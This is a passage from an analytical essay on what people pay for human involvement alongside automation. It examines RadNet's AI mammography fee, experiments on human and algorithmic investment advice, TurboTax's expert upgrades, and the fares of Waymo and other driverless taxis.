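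Patients' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at a single centre, 36.5% of patients agreed that they would pay an extra fee for AI to look for diseases a doctor might miss. But when asked about paying out of pocket if insurance didn't cover it, 57.3% were willing to pay between $20 and $100, and 26.8% would pay nothing.

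People who want a radiologist to read their scan don't necessarily offer to pay more. In *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics*, a representative survey, respondents who chose a radiologist would pay slightly less than those who chose AI. Nearly a third of those who chose a radiologist would pay nothing for a second opinion from AI. They may see the radiologist as part of ordinary care, which they shouldn't have to pay extra for.

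### What the buyers got

A radiologist reads every RadNet patient's mammogram whether or not she pays the extra fee. The fee buys a further check on the radiologist's reading, so it isn't a premium for having a human reader. To find out what women would pay to have a radiologist read their mammograms, a clinic would have to offer a cheaper mammogram read by AI alone.

The fee buys a chance of extra human review. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software rates how suspicious each mammogram is and draws boxes around suspicious spots, and the first radiologist reads the images with its help. If the radiologist sees no reason to call the woman back but the software's rating is above a set threshold, a breast-imaging specialist reviews the case. If the specialist also finds it suspicious, the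 two discuss it and the first radiologist makes the final decision. A speaker at RadNet's investor day described the additional radiologist as breaking the tie, but in this version the specialist only advises. The specialist also never reviews cases that worry the radiologist but that the software doesn't rate above the threshold, so the extra review can add a recall but can't prevent an unnecessary one.

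When RadNet used the procedure for all its eligible patients in 2022, only 8.0% of mammograms went to a specialist for this review. At that rate, 100 customers pay $4,000 in total and eight get an extra reading by a radiologist. That is $500 in fees per extra reading, though the fees also cover the software. Competitors charge about the same for what appears to be software alone. Radiology Business reports that Rayus Radiology charges $40 for an AI reading in Washington State and that SimonMed Imaging charges $50, which includes a breast density report and a risk assessment. If women valued the chance of a specialist's review highly, RadNet could presumably charge more than its rivals.

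Patients would have trouble judging that review even if they wanted to, because they rarely see how a radiologist deals with the AI's warnings. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, discussed disagreements between radiologists and AI with three breast radiologists. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital gave the example of ultrasound software that recommends a biopsy of a lump when the radiologist knows that the lump hasn't changed for a year. Bahl's team doesn't save the software's output, partly because they would then have to justify every disagreement in their reports. Amy Patel's breast centre in Missouri saves it to audit the software's performance. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh pointed out that developers update these programs often, so without a saved copy of the output nobody can prove later what the software found.

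Radiologists found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women who bought RadNet's service, 43% more than the 4.15 per 1,000 among those who declined. According to the RSNA release, 21 of those 43 percentage points came from the service and the other 22 from higher-risk women enrolling more often. A woman whose mother had breast cancer, for example, has more reason to pay for an extra check and is also more likely to have a cancer for it to find.

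Louis and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 370,692 mammograms from before RadNet introduced the procedure with 208,891 from afterwards, at the same 109 sites. Patients neither chose whether to take part nor paid extra, as the company's chief science officer explained in Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*. Cancer detection rose by 21.6%, from 4.59 to 5.58 per 1,000. If the service raises detection among buyers by the same proportion, radiologists would have found about 4.9 cancers per 1,000 buyers without it (5.95 ÷ 1.216). That is still 18% more than among the women who declined, so the buyers were probably at higher risk.

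A comparison between two periods can also mislead, because other things may have changed in the meantime. Louis and colleagues adjusted for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist, and still found an increase. But they lacked the follow-up to report how many cancers the procedure missed or how advanced the cancers were. They also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the extra human specialist. Most of the team work for DeepHealth or own shares in it, and the other two are its consultants.

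Taken at face value, the procedure finds about one more cancer for every 1,000 women, who would pay a total of $40,000 at today's price. About six more of the women are called back for further tests.

### Whether a safer reading should cost extra

Selling the service as an option becomes harder to defend the better it works. If it finds cancers that a radiologist alone would miss, the clinic is knowingly giving a less thorough exam to women who don't pay. All three radiologists on Hall's podcast worried that such fees would keep some patients from getting the technology. Patel opposed charging cash for it and asked what good the algorithms were if some patients didn't have access to them.

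Even a small fee can put people off. In *Effect of Fee Removal on the Use of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2025), Nina Capiro and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the use of 3D mammography after their institution dropped a $45 charge for it. Solomon (2025) reports that use rose from 83.7% to 91.5% of the 13,284 women in the study, with the clearest benefit for underserved patients. Some of that rise might have happened anyway as 3D mammography became more common. The fee was also milder than RadNet's, because the institution refunded it whenever an insurer paid.

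Income also affects who would buy an AI check. In the single-centre survey of imaging patients, 52.0% of patients with high socioeconomic status said they would pay a fee for an AI check, compared with 28.1% of those with low status. So low take-up among poorer women wouldn't mean they cared less about a missed cancer.

RadNet's best evidence that its procedure is fair comes from the period when it was free. Louis and colleagues found that detection rose by 20.4% among Black women and 21.8% among both Hispanic and white women. The procedure can therefore help all three groups about equally if everyone gets it, but these results can't show whether the benefits are still equal now that each woman has to decide whether to spend $40.

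One defence of the fee is that patients might otherwise get no AI reading at all. US insurers have no separate billing code for AI in screening mammography, and a clinic that can't charge anyone for the software may decide not to buy it. Clinics also charged patients for 3D mammography before insurers covered it, but coverage can be slow to arrive. The FDA cleared 3D mammography in 2011, and Capiro's institution did not drop its fee until January 2021.

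## Investors: human advisers, algorithms and the two combined

All of RadNet's patients got a radiologist, so they could not choose between one and the software. In studies of investing, researchers have offered human advisers and algorithms for sale separately, with real money at stake, and have found little sign that people will pay more for the human.

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, recruited 550 working adults in Sweden. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor (about $11) among assets whose payout depended on a coin toss, knowing that one decision would be carried out with real money. Some could then replace all their decisions with those of an algorithm, some with those of a finance professional who would earn exactly what the participant earned, and some with those of a finance professional paid a flat fee of 200 kronor.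 The professionals worked as traders, brokers, fund managers, analysts or investment advisers.

When offered an algorithm, 38% of participants delegated, compared with 26% when offered a professional who shared the client's result and 17% when offered one on a flat fee. Those who delegated then bid up to 50 kronor for the handover, and a random price determined whether it went ahead, as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. On average, they bid 35 kronor for the algorithm, 33 for the professional who shared their result and 31 for the one on a flat fee. All three amounts are under $4, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

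The similar offers overstate how equal demand was, because they exclude everyone who refused to delegate. If those people would have paid nothing, the average across everyone given the choice is about 13 kronor for the algorithm, 9 for the professional who shared the client's result and 5 for the professional on a flat fee. The 50-kronor limit may also have hidden differences among the people willing to pay the most.

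Some of the reluctance to use a human seems to come from how the professional is paid. Delegation rose by 9 percentage points when the professional received the same payoff as the client, and by another 12 when an algorithm replaced that professional. Participants knew that the researchers had programmed the algorithm to maximise their expected profit at whatever risk level they chose. Real investors may have less reason to prefer a commercial algorithm, because the company behind it has its own interests.

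Most participants wanted neither, and 62% kept their own decisions even when they could have the algorithm. Similarly, Filiz reports in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors* that participants consulted an automated adviser in only about 40% of cases and earned less as a result. This apparent algorithm aversion was a preference for their own judgment over the algorithm's, so it is not evidence that they would have paid for a professional's.

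### Buying a stock forecast

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) offered to sell stock forecasts to 311 students at the University of Osaka. Each chart showed participants 12 months of an unnamed company's share price, and they predicted the price 30 days later. A forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. After ten charts, participants could buy advice and forecast the same ten again. The advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, financial analysts or other students, and each participant knew about only one of these sources.

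The researchers gave participants 10 points per chart, which they could spend on advice or keep. Participants bid between 0 and 10 points under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with a separate random price for each chart. At the end, the researchers converted the points from one randomly chosen part of the experiment into cash at 6 yen (about 4 US cents) per point.

| Source of the forecast | Average bid (points) | Highest bid that would have broken even | Average loss when participants bought it |
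|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0 | 3.08 |
| Average of 198 financial analysts | 4.21 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Average of 233 students | 3.02 | 1.11 | 1.43 |

Participants bid about 30 yen for an algorithm's forecast, 25 for the analysts' and 18 for the students'. Yet the algorithm's advice was the worst of the three and hardly improved participants' own forecasts. Even the analysts' forecasts were worth less than half of the average bid.

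The algorithm's lead over the analysts was small enough in this experiment that chance could explain it, and it didn't appear in a second experiment, which Hanaki and colleagues ran with 201 participants in February 2026. This time participants first earned their points through a tedious on-screen slider task, so they were less likely to treat the points as free money. When they read the same descriptions of the sources as before, their opening bids averaged 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts.

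The evidence that people overpay is much stronger. In the second experiment, participants bid 20 times and saw after every round how good the advice was and what it had cost or earned them, whether or not they had bought it. Their bids fell over time but stayed too high. They bid more for the algorithm after its advice had improved their forecasts, largely regardless of whether the improvement had covered the price. Their own forecasts also got better over the rounds, so the advice could improve them less.

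An investor's willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to how good an adviser is, human or automated. Participants were also bidding for forecasts, and none could pay to have an analyst check the algorithm. The analysts' forecast averaged 198 people's forecasts, which is usually more reliable than one person's, so participants might have bid less for a single analyst.

### How much return people would give up

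Several experiments suggest that investors care about returns but not much about whether a human or an algorithm produces them. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports that Germann and Merkle found in 2023 that participants with money at stake focused mainly on returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports no difference in participants' trust or investments between a human and an automated adviser, though the money was imaginary.

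In the investment experiments by Schaap and colleagues, the human expert and the algorithm each had a promised return of either 3% or 21%. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). In a version where they received £1 to invest, the average rating was 4.1, close to the midpoint. Raising the algorithm's promised return from 3% to 21% increased the average rating from 3.1 to 5.1, and raising the expert's by the same amount lowered it by nearly as much.

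Whether participants kept the final say over the investment made a small difference when the investment was imaginary, but no detectable difference when they had a real £1 to invest. People may insist on control when they have no money at stake. But £1 is a very small sum, and someone investing their pension could feel differently.

The gap between returns of 3% and 21% is also far larger than anything an investor pays for a human adviser. Few people would give up 18 percentage points of return to have a human, and the experiment can't show how many would give up a quarter of a point. When both options promised the same return in the imaginary version, ratings leaned slightly towards the expert (3.4 when both returns were low and 3.6 when both were high). Even with a preference that weak, some investors might buy a cheap upgrade to human advice.

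### Advice from a banker who uses AI

Investment companies that offer a human adviser often have software choose the investments and make the adviser available to the client. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of combining the two at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Of these experiments, it comes closest to testing human oversight, because a banker could overrule the AI before the advice reached a customer.

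The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as income, occupation and interest rate, to predict whether the borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time. The AI advice was a risk rating and a recommendation to invest or not.

To produce the combined advice, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They did not see its recommendation, so they couldn't copy it, and they earned €10 for a correct answer on loans drawn at random. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be chance.

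The researchers then approached customers at two branches in late 2021. Customers had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and at least one in ten customers would receive the result of one of their decisions. They made each decision once without advice and once with it. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 got the AI's advice and 42 got advice from a banker who had worked with AI. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group but were told only about the banker, not the AI. This combined advice was the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan, so it was probably steadier than a single banker's. The AI's advice and the combined advice were each right for seven of the ten loans.

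The AI alone and the banker with AI gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. Customers followed that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the share of customers who followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who thought the banker had worked without AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so the increase evidently came from the banker's involvement rather than a belief that two advisers are better than one.

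The banker made more difference for risky loans, where the increase was 21 points, than for safer loans, where it was 9. The 9-point increase could be due to chance. With so few customers, the difference between the two increases could be too, although Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in an online experiment.

Customers also made more money when a banker was involved, because most of the advice was good and they followed more of it. Yang and colleagues put the increase in their payoffs at 45%, but this probably exaggerates the gain in euros, because they calculated it with logarithms, which give very heavy weight to losing everything. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding that loss on 8 loans in every 100 would produce the whole 45% increase, and the average gain would be about €8 per loan.

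In the online experiment, 87 participants saw identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time, whatever its source. Those who believed a banker had been involved still followed it about 7 percentage points more often. Yet before learning who would advise them, participants had guessed that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time and an AI about 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker made people more comfortable with the advice. Their direct evidence for this is limited, because the banker clearly increased emotional trust only among participants who were unsure of their own decisions.

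This gives banks a reason to keep the banker even if she corrects nothing. But Yang and colleagues point out that the same comfort would lead customers to follow bad advice more often.

### Following advice and paying for it

Customers at the savings bank didn't pay for advice, so the experiment can't show how much they would pay for a banker's involvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that better results might make customers willing to pay more over time, but they didn't test this.

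A customer decides whether to pay for advice before she has seen it, based on how much she expects it to help. She decides whether to follow it afterwards, when she has already paid the fee and can compare the advice with her own opinion. She might pay for a second opinion that matches her own and change nothing, or follow free advice that she would never have bought.

In Hanaki and colleagues' second experiment, participants bid similar amounts for the analysts' and the algorithm's advice across the 20 rounds, but followed the analysts' more closely. They moved their forecasts 71% to 77% of the way towards the analysts' figure and 59% to 62% of the way towards the algorithm's. In the first experiment, participants who bid more for advice didn't follow it any more closely. A company that measured only how often clients took its advice could therefore misjudge what they would pay for it.

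The banker helped the savings bank's customers mainly by getting them to act on advice that was no better than the AI's. A customer would pay for that help only if she foresaw that she would ignore good advice from a machine. Most people who expect to ignore advice presumably expect to be right. Although other people overpay for useless forecasts, these people may therefore undervalue a human adviser who would help them.

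People also follow AI advice to a considerable degree when no human is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on the result. After seeing an AI's recommendation, 81% changed their portfolios, generally moving about halfway towards it.

Half of the participants saw an aggressive recommendation and half a cautious one, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Those who saw the aggressive one took more risk but got no detectably better return relative to that risk. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning had no clear effect on how closely participants followed its advice. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so a banker might have influenced them more.

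### What an adviser adds to the bill

Investment companies sell access to human advisers as part of a larger service. Yang and colleagues contrast two American examples, Wealthfront, which manages portfolios automatically, and Vanguard Personal Advisor, which adds human advisers. Such companies commonly charge a percentage of the client's assets each year, so the price of access to an adviser depends on the size of those assets.

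Suppose an automated portfolio costs 0.25% a year and one with access to an adviser costs 0.55%. On a $50,000 portfolio, the fees are $125 and $275, so access to the adviser costs an extra $150 a year. A client with $500,000 would pay an extra $1,500 a year for that access, perhaps for the same number of phone calls.

The difference in fees also compounds. If the investments earn 5% a year before fees, the $50,000 grows to about $126,500 in 20 years with the automated service and $119,500 with the adviser. Unless the adviser improves the client's decisions, choosing the adviser costs the client about $7,000.

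Little of the $150 may be for oversight. An adviser can help a client decide when to retire, how much to save and which debts to pay off first, or sort out what to do with an inheritance. None of this involves checking what the algorithm buys and sells, and an adviser could do it well without ever looking at a trade. (Paid human help with taxes bundles advice and checking in a similar way.)

Reassurance may be worth more to some clients than either planning or oversight. An adviser who prevents a 1% loss on a $50,000 portfolio by talking a client out of panic selling saves the client $500, enough to cover the extra fee for more than three years. Holzmeister and colleagues found that people who delegated asked for more risk than they thought they had taken themselves, an average of 2.8 on a four-point scale compared with 2.6. This fits a theory that trusted money managers give anxious clients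 the confidence to invest. But nearly half of these people had delegated to the algorithm, so an algorithm may be able to provide that confidence too.

Other clients may want somebody to blame. In the same experiment, participants who said they tended to shift blame onto others were more likely to delegate. This link was clearest when the offer was a professional on a flat fee, but the differences between the three offers could be due to chance.

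Holzmeister and colleagues found that human professionals built portfolios with overlapping risk for clients who had asked for different levels, so a cautious client and a bold one could end up with much the same investments. The algorithm applied a fixed formula to each level. A client might reasonably pay for software to check that an adviser's portfolio matches the level of risk they asked for.

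Clients' decisions to stay or leave could reveal more about what they value than the fee does, but these decisions can be hard to interpret. Someone who keeps paying after the adviser's fee rises from $150 to $200 may think the service is worth $200, or may not have noticed the increase. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research on inertia in retirement saving, where people tend to keep whatever arrangement they start with. Leaving takes effort, so it is better evidence of a preference. Even then, a client who follows her adviser to another company has shown that she values that adviser, not necessarily that she wants a human to check the software.

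## Tax returns: paying for a human expert on top of software

American tax filing offers a much larger market test. Intuit sells much the same tax software, TurboTax, with and without a human expert, and customers filed 39 million returns with it in the 2026 season. These customers can pay to add a human to the software, whereas RadNet's patients did the reverse.

In the cheapest version, Do It Yourself, the customer answers questions about income, family and expenses, and the software fills in the forms. An AI assistant explains things along the way, and an automatic check looks for errors before the customer files.

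With Expert Assist, the customer still prepares the return but can ask a tax expert any number of questions by phone, chat or video, and can have an expert review the whole return before filing. Experts see a read-only copy, so the customer makes the corrections. With Expert Full Service, the customer hands over the documents, and an expert prepares the return, goes through it with the customer, signs it and files it. Expert Assist is closer to human oversight of software than Full Service, which is more like hiring an accountant who uses software.

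The price of the expert depends on how complicated the return is. TurboTax lists Expert Assist at $89 to $209 for a federal return. Its software alone is free for the simplest returns and costs $79 for Deluxe and $139 for Premium. The review site WealthVieu gives a price of $139 for Deluxe with an expert.

| Federal return | Software alone | With expert advice and review | Human premium |
|---|---|---|---|
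| Simple: wages and standard deduction | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Deluxe: for example, mortgage interest and donations | $79 | $139 | $60 |
| Premium: for example, self-employment or rental income | $139 | $209 | $70 |

A homeowner who deducts mortgage interest therefore pays $60 more for an expert. Most states also tax income, and WealthVieu lists a state return at $59 with software alone and $64 with an expert, so the premium for filing both returns is $65. The premium is highest for the simplest returns, where an expert has the least to check, but only because the software is free for them.

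The extra $60 or $70 pays for tax advice and a review, but customers have some access to humans without it. Those who buy Deluxe or Premium software can ask a product specialist how to use it, and any customer who receives an audit letter can ask a tax professional questions.

Full Service prices vary so much that they are a poor measure of what customers think an expert is worth. TurboTax's *How much does Full Service cost?* (2025) gives a starting price of $89 in December 2025. The starting list price was later $200, discounted to $100 for people who hadn't used the service the year before. Expert Assist for a simple return was also available for $79, so at the discounted prices, having an expert do the whole return cost only $21 more than having one advise and review.

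### More customers, but not higher prices

Intuit reports the sales of both expert services together, under the name TurboTax Live. In the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, TurboTax Live revenue grew 37% to about $2.8 billion, which was 53% of TurboTax's $5.3 billion (Intuit, 2026). Intuit (2026) had forecast that amount in May. The number of TurboTax Live customers rose 38%, according to Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), so the average customer paid about as much as the year before.

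Intuit publishes the growth in customers but not the total. If they paid an average of $200 to $300 each, including state returns, there were 9 to 14 million of them, or a third to a half of the roughly 28 million online customers who paid anything.

The $2.8 billion includes what people paid for the software as well as the experts. A homeowner who moves from Deluxe software to Deluxe with an expert adds $139 to TurboTax Live revenue but spends only $60 more. TurboTax revenue as a whole grew by only 7%. The growth rates imply that TurboTax Live brought in about $750 million more than the year before, while the rest of TurboTax brought in about $400 million less.

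Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said in the company's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that customers spend at least seven times as much on accounting and tax experts as on software alone. Intuit estimates the American market for tax help from a person at $37 billion and the market for do-it-yourself software at $5 billion. But an accountant's fee covers hours of work that software customers do themselves, so the ratio is a poor measure of what people would pay to have someone check a finished return.

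### Customers who left over price

Sales of the expert services grew, but TurboTax lost customers overall. Online returns fell 2%, from 35.5 million to 34.9 million. In May, Goodarzi said the trouble was among do-it-yourself filers earning less than $50,000 a year and admitted, "We lost on price." By August, price was the main reason customers left TurboTax.

The drop seems to have been entirely among people who paid nothing. Intuit expected their number to fall from about 8 million to 7 million while the number of paying online customers rose by 2%. Some of those who left may have been facing a bill for the first time. TurboTax let people who hadn't used it the year before file free through its mobile app if they started by the end of February. Returning customers whose taxes were too complicated for the free edition had to pay or go elsewhere.

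Many had a cheaper option. The IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, offered free guided software from eight companies to people with incomes of up to $89,000. For them, the premium for an expert can be much larger than the difference between two TurboTax prices. A homeowner earning $45,000 who can file free elsewhere would pay $139 more for the expert version, not $60 more.

Low-income filers left because of the price of the software, and Intuit doesn't report TurboTax Live sales by income, so none of this shows that they care less about having an expert. Management said TurboTax gained share among filers who bring in more revenue each, but those filers don't necessarily earn more. They may have complicated returns or pay for faster refunds.

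Intuit expects TurboTax Live revenue to grow much more slowly in fiscal 2027, at a mid-teens percentage rate. It attributes the slowdown to fewer upgrades from do-it-yourself software after two strong years. Perhaps the customers who most wanted an expert's help have already upgraded, and those who remain think that help is worth less than $60 or $70. Intuit still expects TurboTax Live to grow much faster than TurboTax as a whole, which it forecasts will grow 2% to 3%. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026) reported that Intuit had lowered its forecast for its whole consumer business, but the cause may have been Credit Karma, its personal-finance service, rather than tax.

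### Software users who upgraded, and clients who left an accountant

Someone who moves from a traditional accountant to Expert Assist buys less human work, because she now fills in the return herself and an expert reviews it. Intuit counts her as a new customer for human help, although she has moved towards automation.

Fewer than a quarter of the customers TurboTax Live added in fiscal 2026 can have come straight from an accountant, because more than three-quarters were upgrading from do-it-yourself TurboTax. Some of the rest probably came from rival software or were filing for the first time. The number of TurboTax Live customers who were new to the company grew by 15%, much more slowly than the total number of TurboTax Live customers.

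The upgraders bought more human help than the year before, but their taxes may also have become harder. Someone who had just started freelancing or bought a rental property might have gone to an accountant if TurboTax hadn't offered an expert. New federal deductions for tips, overtime pay and car loan interest also became available that season, and people may have wanted help claiming them. To separate these cases, Intuit would have to look at customers whose income and forms stayed the same from one year to the next. Their upgrades would be much better evidence that people want a human to check the software.

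### What the expert is for

Customers who upgrade may mainly want to avoid the work. This is a likely motive for buying Full Service, where the expert does nearly all of it, and a weaker one for Expert Assist, where the customer still prepares the return. Separate sales figures for the two services would help show how common this motive is. If most of the growth came from Full Service, customers would be paying much of the $2.8 billion for labour they would rather not do themselves.

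TurboTax promises every customer that it will pay any penalty and interest caused by a mistake in its calculations. For customers who pay for an expert, it also covers penalties and interest caused by the expert's errors, such as bad advice on a deduction. It does not pay the extra tax in either case.

The wider guarantee can't be worth much by itself. If an expert's mistake leaves a customer owing $1,000 in tax and a $200 penalty, TurboTax pays the $200 and any interest, and the customer pays the $1,000. The chance of such a penalty would have to be 30% for that cover alone to be worth $60 on average. An expert could justify the fee far more easily by finding money that the customer missed, since finding $600 in one return out of ten would be enough.

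Customers may still overestimate the guarantee, or care more about having someone to blame than about the money. Goodarzi describes the service as "a trusted human expert who reviews, signs and takes accountability" for the return. That description fits Full Service better than Expert Assist, where the expert may be required to sign only if the return needs a lot of advice or preparation. If people mostly want an expert to take responsibility, they should pay noticeably more for a signature than for a review without one.

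Intuit could test this by offering some customers the software with the wider guarantee but no expert, and others an expert's review with only the software's standard guarantee. If the wider guarantee sold nearly as well as the review at the same price, Intuit would learn that many buyers wanted insurance and would accept it without a human.

Some buyers probably just want to stop worrying. "Customers buy confidence, not code," Goodarzi told investors in May, and an expert can give customers confidence without correcting anything, as the banker did at the German savings bank. TurboTax already assures people who use only the software that their return will be 100% accurate, so anyone who took that literally would have no reason to pay an expert to look for errors.

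A good reason not to take it literally is that the expert checks the customer at least as much as the software. The guarantee for software covers calculations, but a return can also be wrong because the customer forgot some income or misunderstood a question. A customer who pays for an expert doesn't necessarily distrust automated decisions, and might be just as happy with software that was better at noticing such mistakes.

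Records of what happens after the sale would show more about oversight than sales figures do. Expert Assist customers can pay for the option of a review and then file without requesting one. Intuit presumably knows how many buyers request the review, how long it takes, how many returns change as a result and by how much. It could also identify customers who keep paying for an expert after several years in which the expert found nothing wrong. They are more likely to be paying for reassurance than for accuracy.

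Intuit plans to use AI to help each expert serve more customers. If experts spend less time on each return as a result, customers may unknowingly pay the same premium for less human attention.

The coming tax season may provide a better test of price. *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Intuit is giving up some revenue now to win customers back, partly by earning less from do-it-yourself filers at first. If Deluxe software fell to $49 and the version with an expert stayed at $139, the premium for the expert would rise from $60 to $90. Existing customers who then dropped the expert, and whose taxes hadn't changed, would probably value one at between $60 and $90.

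## Driverless taxis and aircraft with fewer pilots

In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxi rides have cost more on average than comparable Uber or Lyft rides with human drivers. TurboTax, by contrast, charges extra for a human.

The best price comparisons come from Obi, an app that compares taxi fares. It collected nearly 90,000 quotes in San Francisco in April 2025 and about 94,000 more across the Bay Area between late November 2025 and New Year's Day. The table combines figures from TechCrunch and from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

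| Service | Driver's seat | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Average wait, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Empty | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | Human driver | $15.58 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | Human driver | $14.44 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | Employee supervising the software | not yet running | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

In April 2025, a Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft. By the winter, the gaps had narrowed to 12.7% and 27.3%. The gap with Uber fell from $4.85 to $2.22. Waymo's price cut accounts for 74 cents of the drop, and Uber's higher fares account for the rest.

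Obi's figures are prices the companies quoted, not fares that riders paid. But Hawkins (2026) reports in *Tesla's robotaxis are cheaper than Waymo, but the wait times are longer* that Waymo was providing 450,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in December 2025.

The price gap with Uber may have shrunk further since then. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* puts Uber's median price at $18.01, up 10.3% in a year, and Lyft's at $14.99, up 7.1%. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that rides with Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, could, like Waymo's, cost more than Uber's.

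People who start using Waymo don't give up human drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers who first tried Waymo in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they took about 25 rides each, about 16 of them with Uber. Their Uber trips had fallen by 13.8% in a year, close to the 13.2% fall among customers who never tried Waymo. The 268 customers were unusually heavy Uber users in three regions, so later adopters may behave differently.

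### What else the higher fare pays for

The extra $2.22 for the average Waymo ride would be a negative human premium if the driver were the only difference between a Waymo and an Uber, but tips alone could account for it. Uber's quote leaves out the tip, so a rider who adds 15% to the average Uber fare pays $20.09, or 40 cents more than for a Waymo.

The cars also differ, so some Waymo customers may simply want the nicer one. Waymo's San Francisco riders have mostly travelled in electric Jaguars, while an ordinary Uber could be almost any saloon. People pay for better cars with human drivers too. Gridwise found that premium services made up 20.1% of Uber trips in the second quarter of 2026.

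Other riders want to be alone so they can make a private phone call or sit in silence, and some may feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. This motive comes closest to a true negative premium, and it resembles that of the AI-assistant users who would pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. In *As the race for autonomy heats up*, Molla reports that Obi's chief revenue officer saw some of this motive in the 2025 prices and spoke of a "real preference to sometimes be in the car without a driver". But Molla also describes Waymo as a novelty that is popular with tourists, and someone who pays $5 extra to try a driverless car once may never do it again. By January 2026, the same executive told TechCrunch that the novelty was wearing off in the Bay Area.

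Waymo's price premium changes with the time of day, which suggests that scarcity matters more than any of these tastes. SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You* reports that in Obi's 2025 data, a Waymo cost only $1 or $2 more than its rivals at 5 a.m. but about $9.50 more than an Uber and $11 more than a Lyft at peak times. Riders' dislike of drivers is unlikely to grow that much at rush hour. Uber can attract more drivers by raising fares, whereas Waymo has a fixed number of cars, which was 1,500 across all its cities in May 2025.

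Waymo has so few cars that its price depends on the customers willing to pay the most. Suppose 1,000 people want a ride at 6 p.m. and Waymo can carry 50 of them. It can charge what the 50 highest bidders would pay, perhaps $5 more than Uber, even if the other 950 would pay nothing extra or would want a discount. If it can carry 200, it has to set a price that the 200th-highest bidder will accept. The premium could therefore fall as the fleet grows, even if nobody's opinion of drivers changes.

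Waymo riders also waited about two and a half minutes longer than Uber riders in the winter, so the higher fare didn't buy them a faster pickup. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a later, invitation-only plan that offers priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits. If the credits apply to the whole fare, someone who spends $300 a month, or about 15 average rides, gets the fee back in credits. The subscription price is therefore weak evidence of what members would pay to skip the queue.

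### Tesla and Apollo Go

Tesla's Bay Area service is the closest of the four to human oversight of an automated system, because an employee sits at the wheel and can take over from the software. It is also by far the cheapest, at $11.52 less than Waymo, but that doesn't show that riders dislike having a supervisor in the car. Tesla probably subsidises the rides to win customers, as Axios points out, and it had about 156 cars in the area compared with Waymo's 1,000 or so. Many riders may well put up with a 15-minute wait because the ride costs $8.

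In China, a driverless taxi can be cheaper than one with a driver. A rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) paid 7 or 8 yuan (about $1) for a trip with Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, and thought an ordinary taxi would have cost about 30. Another mentioned coupons for 30% or 40% off. Waymo launched as a premium service and Apollo Go is using discounts to gain market share, so their fares reflect the companies' strategies more than how much riders value a driver.

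Uber could run a much better test because it offers Waymo cars through its own app in some cities. It could show riders a car with a driver and a driverless car with the same wait, and vary the two prices at random. Riders' choices would show how many want a discount to go without a driver and how many would pay extra to go without one.

### What riders told Obi

Obi surveyed more than 500 riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix for its 2025 report. According to In Business Magazine's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, 70% of those who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and 42.7% of all respondents would pay up to $10 more for it. About 40% would pay nothing extra. Riders' top concerns were safety, technical failure and hacking.

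These answers fit a market in which some people have a negative human premium and many do not. Waymo's fleet is small enough that it could fill its cars without the 40%. The 70% is probably higher than it would be among riders in general, because people who like the idea of a driverless car are more likely to have tried one. Survey respondents also pay nothing to say they prefer Waymo, which may help explain why the adopters in YipitData's panel still took most of their rides with Uber.

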